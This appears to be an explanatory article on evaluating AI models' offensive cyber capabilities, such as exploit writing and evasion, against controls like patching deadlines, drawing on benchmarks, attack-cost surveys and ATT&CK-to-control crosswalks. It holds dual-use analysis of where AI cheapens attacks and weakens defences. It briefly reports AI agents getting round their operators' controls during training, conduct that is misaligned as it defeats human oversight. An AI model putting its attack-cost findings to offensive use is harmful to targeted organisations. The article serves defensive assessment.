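# Evaluating new AI capabilities against existing cybersecurity controls, and keeping the evaluation current

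## What does it mean to evaluate an AI capability against a security control?

Evaluating an AI capability against a security control means determining whether the control still protects an organisation once attackers can use an AI model with that capability. Security controls include patching deadlines, identity checks, divided networks and encryption. Security staff chose and tuned most of them to stop human attackers, who tire, make mistakes and cost money. The evaluation draws on both AI model testing and security control assessment, and assessors have to repeat it as models improve.

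Monthly patching is a convenient first example. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it normally publishes a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. Publication also shows attackers where to look, so anyone who has not installed the patch becomes a possible target. Companies that follow PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, must install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of release, according to the PCI Security Standards Council. They set their own time frames for other patches, based on their assessment of the risk.

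A one-month patching deadline is safe only if attackers usually need longer than a month to develop a working attack. Let D be the number of days a company takes to install a patch after its release, and T the number of days after release at which attackers have a working attack. If T is smaller than D, the company is exposed for D − T days. With D at 30 and T at 45, there is no exposure. If T falls to 10, the company is exposed for 20 days, and if T falls to 1, for 29 days, even though it has changed nothing and still passes its audit. T differs from flaw to flaw, so a deadline protects against only some of them. That share depends on how quickly attackers actually work, which researchers estimate from records of real attacks. No deadline helps if attackers knew of the flaw before the patch existed.

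*Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a control as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. The monthly deadline is a control. A control assumption is what must be true of attackers' speed, cost or skill for the control to protect as intended. For the monthly deadline, the assumption is that T usually exceeds 30 days. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, for example how often and how quickly it turns a published flaw into a working attack. The evaluation is relevant to the control only through what it shows about the assumption. A model may do very well on a test without making the deadline less safe, if a lack of the tested skill was never what slowed attackers down.

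### Where the assumptions sit

Control assumptions are seldom easy to find, because the documents that organisations work from mostly describe the defender's side.

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must implement a minimum set of them, and any other organisation may use the catalogue. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the patching control, SI-02, in *System and Information Integrity*. The control requires organisations to identify and correct flaws, test updates for side effects before installing them, and install them within an "organization-defined time period". Each organisation chooses that period based on what it believes about attackers. NIST expects organisations to record a risk-based reason for such choices in their security plans. If a plan gives only the period, an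 assessor has to reconstruct the belief behind it.

NIST also publishes three baselines, ready-made selections from the catalogue for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The choice between them depends on how much harm a breach would do, not on how strong the likely attacker is. The working assumptions NIST lists for the baselines concern the organisation: its information stays useful for days or weeks, its systems have many users and sit on networks, and it has the staff and money to run the controls. None of them quantifies attackers' speed or cost. According to a footnote, the baselines take account of threats as far as is feasible, given how quickly threats change.

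The NIST baselines do not address advanced persistent threats, meaning well-resourced attackers who work patiently on a chosen target. Organisations that face such attackers will probably need further controls from the catalogue. If an AI model gives an ordinary criminal group some of the skill and persistence once typical of a state agency, an organisation can fall outside the conditions NIST assumed for its baseline, even if its own systems have not changed.

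The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 is more general. It describes outcomes that an organisation should achieve but doesn't prescribe how to achieve them (NIST, 2024). The outcomes fall under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. SaltyCloud's *NIST CSF 2.0* (2026), a software vendor's guide, counts 22 categories and 106 subcategories beneath them. Patching belongs mainly under Protect, but knowing which machines run the flawed software comes under Identify, and noticing an intruder who got in before the patch was applied comes under Detect. An organisation can describe its present and intended state in a profile. The first step in drawing one up is to write down the facts and assumptions it rests on, such as "attackers usually need more than a month".

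Two further tools describe the attacker's side. An attack chain is the sequence of stages through which an attacker passes, and the best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven:

1. Reconnaissance: studying the target.
2. Weaponisation: preparing the means of attack.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: using a flaw to make it run.
5. Installation: securing a lasting foothold.
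6. Command and control: steering the foothold from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: theft, sabotage or extortion.

Patching defends against the fourth stage of the chain. The chain is useful because an attacker has to get through every stage, so help with one stage may not help with the whole attack. Google DeepMind later used this idea as the basis of a framework for evaluating AI models.

MITRE ATT&CK is finer-grained. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, compiles it from observed attacks. It groups them by tactics, the attacker's goals, and techniques, the methods for reaching those goals. For example, gaining initial access to a network is a tactic, and exploiting a flaw in a public-facing application is one technique for it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, publishes a table that maps ATT&CK techniques to SP 800-53 controls, including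 SI-02.

### Securing AI, defending with AI, withstanding AI

"AI and cybersecurity" can refer to any of three problems: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, guidance issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, separates them. The problems overlap, and Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the profile, expects every organisation to face all three, but they call for different evidence.

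Securing AI systems concerns the AI that an organisation builds or runs itself. For example, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, they address incidents during training and testing in which AI agents act without instruction and get round their operators' controls. Even if a developer followed all ten, a hospital would still not know whether its own patching deadline is short enough.

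Even if a hospital owns no AI, it needs to know whether its existing security controls will hold against attackers who use AI. Evaluating an AI capability against a control is meant to answer that question.

The evaluation includes defensive uses of AI when they change how well a control performs. Alex Kantchelian, a Google engineer, described one case at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). Google, like most companies, restricts documents with access control lists, which name the people who may open each file. A list cannot stop an attacker who has taken over a listed employee's machine, so Kantchelian's team trained a model to estimate whether a given employee would plausibly open a given document. The team used past accesses as normal examples and random pairs of employees and documents that had never occurred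 as abnormal ones. In two years of use, the system caught the early reconnaissance of a red team (staff who attack their own company as an exercise) and insiders who were collecting documents for a competing business. An assessment of the access lists alone would miss this improvement in protection because the lists themselves had not changed.

Such additions also bring assumptions. Systems that learn from data rely on patterns, which attackers can manipulate to avoid detection. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that the usual ways of hardening a system against this tend to make it less accurate. An antivirus product that is harder to deceive may therefore be worse at recognising new malware.

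Even specialists can easily confuse securing AI with defending against it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, mostly about incidents involving AI systems. Participants also warned that people may be too slow to respond to an automated attack or to an AI agent that goes wrong. Handling the agent failure is part of securing AI, while handling an automated attack on an ordinary company is part of defending against it. For such attacks, the warning calls into question a control assumption in nearly every incident-response plan, that people will have time to read the alert and decide what to do.

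The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's official term for AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents. The web page for the Cyber AI Profile is now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, but the draft keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that usage remained uneven. In an agency's security guidance, the term simply means AI, whereas AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

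### How model testing and control assessment came to be separate

Assessments from 2019 to 2021 examined how machine learning would affect attack and defence in general. At the 2019 National Academies workshop, the moderator, John Manferdelli of Northeastern University, began by saying that attackers have an advantage. They choose their moment and may prepare for months or years, while defenders must defend against everything at once, wait a long time for new defences to reach their networks, and have few ways to measure how well they are doing. The panel then discussed whether machine learning could reduce that advantage.

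The National Academies record that in 2019 Dave Baggett, whose company INKY sells email protection, expected software to take over the filtering of phishing emails entirely (phishing is the use of forged messages to steal credentials or money). He thought that email phishing could soon stop working as a way in, and that the market would show this within three to five years. In 2024, phishing emails were still a common way into organisations. Baggett was right that software can compare an email's apparent brand with its true sender far faster than a person can, but his reasoning relied on how attackers forged emails in 2019. He also had a product to sell, though he did expect attackers to move on to text and voice messages.

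Musser and Garriott (2021) made a more cautious and systematic assessment in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. They reviewed the academic literature on four areas of defence: prevention, detection, response and recovery, and "active defence", which includes deceiving and studying attackers. They expected machine learning to bring defenders incremental gains, not a transformation, unless there were further breakthroughs, and judged that it would favour neither attack nor defence overall. They thought software could take over some forms of vulnerability discovery, but that many of the most far-reaching possibilities still needed significant advances.

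Their proviso about breakthroughs has mattered more than the forecast. AI models that write and run code and carry out long tasks as agents have since supplied the kind of advances they had in mind. The more durable part of the report is its distinction between two standards of success. The counterfactual standard asks where defenders would be without machine learning, while the historical standard asks whether they are safer than they used to be. In some industries, the number of events that might signal an attack had grown from several hundred to several million a day, so a filter could be indispensable and still leave its owner no safer than ten years earlier. The same can be true of any control that a defender improves with AI while attackers improve too.

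Around 2023, AI developers and government institutes began testing individual models for dangerous cyber skills, often before release. This most likely became a separate practice because general-purpose models are harder to evaluate than a tool like Kantchelian's detector, which had one job and which its builders could judge where they used it. The developer of a general-purpose model discovers some of its abilities only by testing, and cannot know whose network an attacker will use it against. Control assessors know one organisation's systems in detail and check whether its controls are in place and effective, but they may not see a new model before attackers can use it.

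US policy still treats AI evaluation and cyber defence as parallel tasks. An executive order of June 2026, as summarised in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to develop evaluation frameworks for advanced AI systems and to strengthen the government's cyber defences. Different people thus tend to review a model's test results and an organisation's audit findings.

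### From a test result to a decision

Getting from one desk to the other takes a chain of inference with six links. In the patching case it might run as follows.

1. Measured capability: in a test, a model turns published flaws into working attacks within a day.
2. Attack step: this speeds up weaponisation and exploitation.
3. Control: the patching deadline guards exploitation, and other controls limit what follows.
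4. Remaining protection: with a 30-day deadline, the gap for flaws of this kind grows to as much as 29 days.
5. Decision: the organisation shortens the deadline for systems that face the internet.
6. Review date: it sets a day on which to look at the question again.

Each step in this reasoning can be wrong. The test may understate the model's capability because testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time, or overstate it because they chose easy flaws or ones whose solutions were in the model's training data. Even an accurate result is only known to hold for the software tested, which may be very different from the organisation's own.

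Evaluators can easily overstate how much a new AI capability helps attackers. If a criminal group spends most of its time finding suitable victims, saving it a week of programming changes little. Evaluators can also understate the help by treating a model as harmless until it can complete a whole attack unaided, even though a human attacker needs help only with the hard stages.

Matching a step to a control can fail because the control isn't always applied in practice. A table may match a technique to SI-02 even though the organisation has forgotten an old server that nobody patches. The match can also leave out other controls that limit the damage. If a segmented network confines an intruder to one unimportant machine, a late patch does less harm than you would expect from the missed deadline alone.

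Remaining protection is the hardest link to quantify, because a weakened control can still protect in part. A 30-day deadline, for example, still protects against flaws that the model cannot exploit and attackers who do not use the model. Defenders may also get faster. SI-02 requires organisations to test updates before installing them, which is one reason deadlines are not shorter. If AI speeds up this testing, D can fall along with T, and an assessor who updates only T will overstate the loss of protection.

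A correct analysis can still lead to a poor decision. A company may keep the 30-day limit because the standard allows it, even though that is the maximum and a shorter limit is also allowed. Or it may order a three-day limit that its staff cannot meet. NIST warns that municipalities, first responders and small businesses may lack the resources that its baselines assume.

A failure in the review date is the hardest to notice, because nothing visible happens when a conclusion goes out of date. Control catalogues change slowly by design. NIST puts proposed changes to its baselines through public review to keep them stable, although it announced with release 5.2.0 of SP 800-53 that it now also accepts suggestions for that catalogue at any time. An organisation therefore cannot leave the timing of its reviews to the catalogue. Under FedRAMP's text of SI-04, the control on system monitoring, it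 must adjust its monitoring when the risk changes. SI-02 has no such clause for the patching deadline, so an organisation that wants its deadline to change with attackers' speed has to write that condition itself.

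## How is a measured AI capability traced to the steps of an attack?

AI developers usually report a model's cyber skill as a score, such as the share of puzzles it solved or questions it answered correctly. A hospital's security staff can do little with such a score. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new model that does very well at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled form. The paper points out that defenders cannot infer from the score whether to buy tools against reverse engineering or rewrite their incident-response plans. That decision depends on how often attackers need to reverse-engineer software and how much of their effort it takes.

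Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose using the cost of an attack to link a score to a defence. An expert may need months to discover a previously unknown flaw, and more time to write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to attack a system. Because of these costs, complex attacks have mostly been limited to well-funded groups. They think the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could greatly reduce the cost of the most expensive stages.

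### A price index for attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues propose a basket of typical attacks, modeled on the basket of goods used to measure inflation. Statisticians cannot track every price, so they choose goods that households typically buy, weight each good by how much people spend on it, and price the basket again at intervals. With the basket of attacks, evaluators would work out the cost of each stage of each attack, then estimate how much a new model reduces it.

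Let s be a stage's share of an attack's total cost, and r the fraction of that stage's cost that a model removes. The attack's total cost falls by a fraction equal to the sum of s × r over all stages. If a model halves the cost of a stage that makes up 36% of the total, the attacker saves 18%. Halving the cost of a stage that makes up 3% saves only 1.5%, which the attacker will hardly notice.

To fill the basket, the team studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with public lists of major incidents and breach reports from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They looked for attacks that are common, do serious harm and would probably become easier with AI, and settled on seven types:

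- phishing;
- malware, including ransomware;
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties;
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form;
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit.

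The 12,000 records are much better evidence of what attackers tried to do with AI than of how much it helped them. Many of the examples are mundane, such as looking up published flaws or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. Part of the data comes from Google's observations of how known groups used its Gemini models, and that part would not include a gang that runs an open model on its own machines.

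The next step is bottleneck analysis. A bottleneck is a stage of an attack that is costly or difficult for the attacker, so making it cheaper changes the whole attack. The team chose thirteen notorious attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach, and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. For each stage, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google specialist of median skill would need to carry it out without AI. They gave ranges, rated their own confidence and reviewed one another's figures. The team then converted days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost as a bottleneck.

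| Stage | Attacks (of 13) where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Weaponisation, where attackers prepare their exploits and malware, came first. On average it cost about five months of an expert's pay. With so few cases, though, one attack can change an average a lot. Excluding SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500.

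The choice of cases matters too, because the team picked attacks that caused or could have caused catastrophic harm, whereas a small clinic is more likely to face a criminal with a list of stolen passwords. The reference attacker is also unusually skilled. A Google specialist can write an exploit given time, but many criminals cannot write one at all, so AI may help them far more than the cost shares suggest. In an earlier study by RAND, a US research institute, help from AI made no statistically significant difference to people attempting offensive tasks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI agents available by April 2026 had made such capabilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise.

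Bottlenecks can also change as AI makes some steps cheaper. Suppose AI removes 90% of the cost of weaponisation and changes nothing else. The average attack becomes about a third cheaper, weaponisation falls to roughly 5% of the new total, and reconnaissance rises from 19% to 28%. Under the 10% rule, weaponisation is then no longer a bottleneck, and an even better exploit-writing model would save the attacker little. Price statisticians face a related problem when a good becomes cheap, because people buy more of it and the old basket no longer matches what they buy. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in the same way and plan to keep updating their own basket.

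Once evaluators know the bottlenecks, they design tests for them, ideally in simulated networks with realistic defences and incomplete information. They can measure how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The last stage of the framework combines these measurements into a cost differential score, which rises with the model's potential to make attacks cheaper. The score is still an aim in the 2025 paper. For the one model they tested, Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a heat map of possible savings, but no cost differential in dollars or days.

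### Eleven challenges out of fifty

That model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models. The test consisted of 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system or complete another attack task to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. Pattern Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, supplied the challenges from a private library, so the model was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The model could enter 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

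The model's success rate was 40% in operational security (staying hidden and untraceable), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in reconnaissance and 6.25% in vulnerability exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also concluded that evaluators had focused on exploitation and neglected evasion and persistence, where AI showed significant potential.

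The percentages are less precise than they look because each is based on few challenges. If each challenge counts once, the 50 challenges can be divided in only one way that gives these percentages: 6 of 15 solved, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The reconnaissance figure therefore reflects a single solved challenge, and a second would have doubled it. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 68% for operational security and from 0.2% to 30% for exploitation. The model was probably better at operational security than at exploitation, but the order of the other skills could easily be due to chance.

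Part of the gap may also reflect the choice of tasks, if the operational security tasks were easier on average. Experts judged the difficulty levels, using public challenges as a guide, and the paper gives no breakdown by skill and difficulty together. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model may have done better at operational security because it required fewer long sequences of perfect syntax. The model typically failed by using wrong command options, choosing generic strategies, or looping through small variations on something that had already failed.

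The 30-command limit probably affected some skills more than others. An intruder on a live network may well have to use that few commands, because each one risks setting off an alarm, but someone developing an exploit on a private machine can work for weeks. A low exploitation score under this limit is therefore weak evidence that the model could not help with exploit development at all.

More fundamentally, Rodriguez and colleagues inferred the savings rather than observed them. A solved challenge shows that a model can do a task. To calculate the saving, an evaluator also needs three things that a success rate doesn't measure: how long a person would have taken, what the failed attempts cost, and how much time someone spent checking the output.

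The team's own cost survey also weakens its advice on evasion. The team connects the high evasion scores mainly with installation and with command and control, so even a model that eliminated the cost of both steps would cut the average attack's cost by only 9.6%. Defenders still have reason to worry about evasion because an intruder who stays hidden is more likely to succeed, a benefit that the cost survey doesn't measure.

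### Exploitation a year later

Some of the weaknesses soon faded. In July 2025, Anthropic (2025) published tests, run with Pattern Labs, in which its Claude Opus 4 model was markedly better at changing its approach when something failed. That autumn, Google returned to its 50 challenges and concentrated on the 12 hard ones. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits the Gemini 2.5 models with solving 6 of the 12 and Gemini 3 Pro with solving 11. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted them because they judged that it could probably have solved those challenges properly.

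The scores of 1 of 12 and 11 of 12 were measured under different conditions. For the later score, Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. The model could also run scripts and search the web. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance and 200 make success almost certain. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns in general that scores on security benchmarks are comparable only when the settings match. For exploit development, counting a single success may be the more realistic rule, because an attacker can fail many times in private and needs only one working exploit.

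Google also regrouped the skills into reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Exploitation is no longer a separate category, so new results can't simply extend the March 2025 ranking. Google added 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages that the model must complete in order. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these challenges. It passed Google's alert threshold, which serves as an early warning, but Google judged it to be below the critical level, at which a model would help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm.

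The largest documented jump in AI models' ability to exploit software flaws came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and at first released it only to selected partners. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared the two models on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

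A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where outside data enters the software. The team used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause, from a simple crash to full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got as far as the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets.

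Mythos Preview also found flaws that people had missed for decades. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With no human help after the first request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives complete control of a server. Anthropic's team counted thousands more high- and critical-severity findings. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

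Carlini and colleagues supply some of the cost information that the 2025 tests lacked. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old bug along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, so the total is the fair figure to use. At the salary in DeepMind's survey, $20,000 pays for about two weeks of an expert's time. The model also took only hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. The team also gave it 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of those.

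It found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. It also could not produce a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that isolates a cloud service's customers from one another. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are still different skills, so an evaluation that reports only the first can overstate the threat.

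Two newer benchmarks measure exploitation more systematically, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on both. ExploitBench consists of 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its choice, on 21 of them, while no other model reached it on any flaw with the same test software. ExploitGym uses 898 patched flaws and allows two hours for each, with some security protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times by the intended route, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

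Not everyone saw the jump at first. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an analysis by the independent research group Epoch AI, attributes the confusion partly to tests of an earlier version of the model and partly to benchmarks on which the leading models already scored near 100%, which can hide a large difference between them. When Epoch AI included newer benchmarks, it found a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

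Later models have not all improved equally at both finding flaws and exploiting them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of those it published. Defenders therefore need to know which skill a headline score measures, even when comparing models from the same company.

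A company that had ranked exploitation last among its priorities because of the March 2025 scores would have had to reverse them within thirteen months. For planning defences, the cost survey was a better guide than those scores to where AI would eventually matter. The experts estimated what people pay to carry out attacks without AI, and that changes slowly. They had already identified weaponisation as the most expensive stage, and cheap exploits affect that stage most.

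The survey also limits what we can conclude from the exploit results. If AI made both weaponisation and exploitation free, the average attack in the survey would still cost a little over half as much as before, because the attacker would still have to choose a target, get in, stay connected and do something profitable. For a similar reason, Cheng and colleagues call for benchmarks that cover more stages of the attack chain.

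### Tests built on ATT&CK

DeepMind's framework sorts costs by the seven broad stages of Lockheed Martin's attack chain. MITRE ATT&CK has a finer list of techniques, which evaluators can use to compare a model with what particular groups of attackers have been seen to do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the Lockheed Martin chain and ATT&CK among the frameworks that people often use to model AI-enabled attacks. It also advises developers to write down what an attack requires and how skilled the assumed attacker is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which is mainly about estimating risk with probability models, recommends mapping tests to ATT&CK so that they do not all measure one class of attack, such as breaking into websites.

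MITRE's own attempt, *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), appeared a month before DeepMind's framework. It presents three very different trial benchmarks as an alternative to all-or-nothing puzzles. One is a multiple-choice test of offensive knowledge, on which DeepSeek-R1 was the first model to answer over 90% correctly. According to GBHackers (2025), a security news site, the test has 183 questions, whose details change so that models can't rely on memorised answers. Another benchmark gives the model data about a company's user accounts and permissions, in which it has to find routes for an attacker. GBHackers reports that Mixtral 8x22B scored 60% on the simple cases and did worse on the complex ones.

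In the remaining benchmark, the model acts as an attacker inside CyberLayer, MITRE's network simulation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks*, Marissa Dotter of MITRE describes CyberLayer as practically indistinguishable from a real system and explains that OCCULT judges models against catalogued techniques such as those in ATT&CK. OCCULT thus covers knowledge, analysis and action, and an evaluator can see where a model knows a technique but fails to carry it out. However, a percentage of correct answers doesn't measure time or money, so an assessor who wants to know how much cheaper an attack has become still needs something like DeepMind's survey.

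Matching individual tasks to ATT&CK also doesn't show whether a model can complete a whole attack, because an early mistake can make every later step fail. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites results from CAIBench, a collection of security benchmarks, showing that performance on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a whole operation. Consistent with that finding, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard tasks but completed none of 13 full attacks. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI testing company Irregular, replaces separate tasks with scenarios in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Anthropic added it to the tests it reported for Claude Opus 5.

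*Synthetic APTs* (2026) scores whole operations technique by technique. In its experiments, AI agents imitated known groups, such as the Russian group APT28, in a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks and defences. The researchers then checked which of the techniques that ATT&CK lists for each group had appeared. Defenders can use the resulting checklist to look up the controls for each technique. The checklist is less informative about reliability, because a technique counts as observed if it appeared even once across the experiments with that group. If a technique is missing, the agent may have been unable to use it or may have found an easier way.

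The checklist covers only techniques that could be used on the range's simulated networks. These networks had Windows and Linux machines, network equipment, and web and mail services, so the researchers left out techniques for phones, industrial control systems, cloud services and Apple computers. A hospital that keeps its patient records in the cloud could not use the checklist to assess attacks on that part of its systems.

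## How are attack steps matched to the controls that guard them?

Once testers know which attack techniques an AI model makes easier, assessors usually find the controls that guard against them in a crosswalk, a table that links the entries of one catalogue to those of another. MITRE ATT&CK has several hundred techniques and sub-techniques, and SP 800-53 has more than a thousand controls and control enhancements, so few organisations could compare the two by hand.

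The Center for Threat-Informed Defense first released its crosswalk between ATT&CK and SP 800-53 in 2020, with more than 6,000 links. Its analysts started from the mitigations that ATT&CK already lists for most techniques, such as "Update Software" or "Network Segmentation". For each mitigation, they read the techniques it applies to and picked out the SP 800-53 controls that would implement it. They then checked each technique separately and linked a control to it only if the control would help against that technique. They left out controls that only require an organisation to write policies and procedures.

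### One technique, from attack to control

In the technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application", numbered T1190, an attacker uses a flaw in, say, a hospital's appointment website to get into its network. A model that writes exploits quickly makes this technique much cheaper. ATT&CK lists several mitigations for it, and each leads to one or more controls. Five of these paths look like this:

| ATT&CK mitigation | SP 800-53 control | Effect on the attack |
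|---|---|---|
| Update Software (M1051) | SI-02, flaw remediation | Removes the flaw |
| Vulnerability Scanning (M1016) | RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Finds the server that has the flaw |
| Network Segmentation (M1030) | SC-07, boundary protection | Keeps the web server apart from internal systems |
| Privileged Account Management (M1026) | AC-06, least privilege | Limits what a hijacked program may do |
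| Application Isolation and Sandboxing (M1048) | SC-39, process isolation | Confines the hijacked program |

SI-02 and RA-05 help only if the hospital finds and repairs the flaw before the attack arrives, so faster exploit writing threatens them directly. The other three controls limit what an intruder can do after the exploit has worked, so how long it took to write doesn't affect them. A different AI skill, such as finding a way through a segmented network, could still weaken them, and the assessor would have to look that skill up separately.

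Assessors can also start from a control and look up the techniques it guards against. SI-02 guards against T1190 and against attackers who use a flaw to gain higher privileges on a machine or to attack services on other machines inside the network. An assessor who has concluded that 30 days is too long to wait before patching the website should therefore also ask whether internal servers are patched soon enough, since many organisations patch them later.

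A link in the crosswalk shows only that a control is relevant to a technique, not how well the control works or what has to be true of the attacker. The link for SI-02 is the same for a hospital that installs patches within three days and one that takes ninety.

### Naming countermeasures and counting coverage

SP 800-53 describes many controls broadly. "Boundary protection", for example, can mean a firewall, a proxy server or a separate network for visitors. D3FEND, a catalogue of countermeasures that MITRE released in 2021 with NSA funding, names individual methods, such as inbound traffic filtering. It groups them by purpose, including hardening a system, detecting an intruder, isolating part of a network, deceiving the attacker and evicting them.

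D3FEND connects attacks to countermeasures through digital artefacts, which are things that both touch, such as a file, a running program or network traffic. Someone attacking the hospital's website has to send it traffic from the internet, so countermeasures that filter or analyse inbound traffic might stop the attack. An analyst who knows which artefacts a new attack method touches can list possible countermeasures before anyone has recorded a defence against it. These are only candidates, because MITRE doesn't rate how effective the countermeasures are, and it derived many of them from patents, which describe what an invention should do.

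The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit organisation, went a step further and calculated how many techniques a set of controls covers. CIS publishes its own list of 153 recommended measures, called safeguards, and marks 56 of them as the minimum for any organisation. For version 2.0 of its Community Defense Model, published in 2021, CIS used incident reports to choose five common types of attack: malware, ransomware, web application hacking, insider misuse and targeted intrusion. It listed the ATT&CK techniques that attackers use in each type, and then linked the safeguards to those techniques. The coverage of a set of safeguards is

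coverage = techniques on the list that at least one safeguard guards against ÷ all techniques on the list.

Across the five types, the 56 basic safeguards covered 77% of the techniques, and all 153 covered 91%. For ransomware alone, the figures were 78% and 92%.

The share of attacks that the safeguards stop could be higher or lower than these percentages. It could be higher because an attack needs several steps to succeed, and blocking one essential step can be enough. But many ATT&CK techniques are alternatives, so if a company guards nine of ten ways into its network, a capable attacker may use the tenth. The percentages also weight every technique equally, whether it takes the attacker an hour or five months, unlike Google DeepMind's cost survey.

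The measure also doesn't show how many safeguards defend against each technique. By the CIS figures, the 97 additional safeguards raise coverage by only 14 percentage points, but many of them provide a second or third defence against techniques that the basic set already covers. That matters a great deal if AI weakens the first defence. Suppose an attack uses ten techniques and a company guards against eight, five of them by patching alone. Its coverage is 80%. If AI makes the patching deadline useless, coverage falls to 30%, but it would stay at 80% if each of those five had a second sound safeguard. An assessor can run this check for any control by removing it from the crosswalk and recalculating coverage.

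### What the Cyber AI Profile adds

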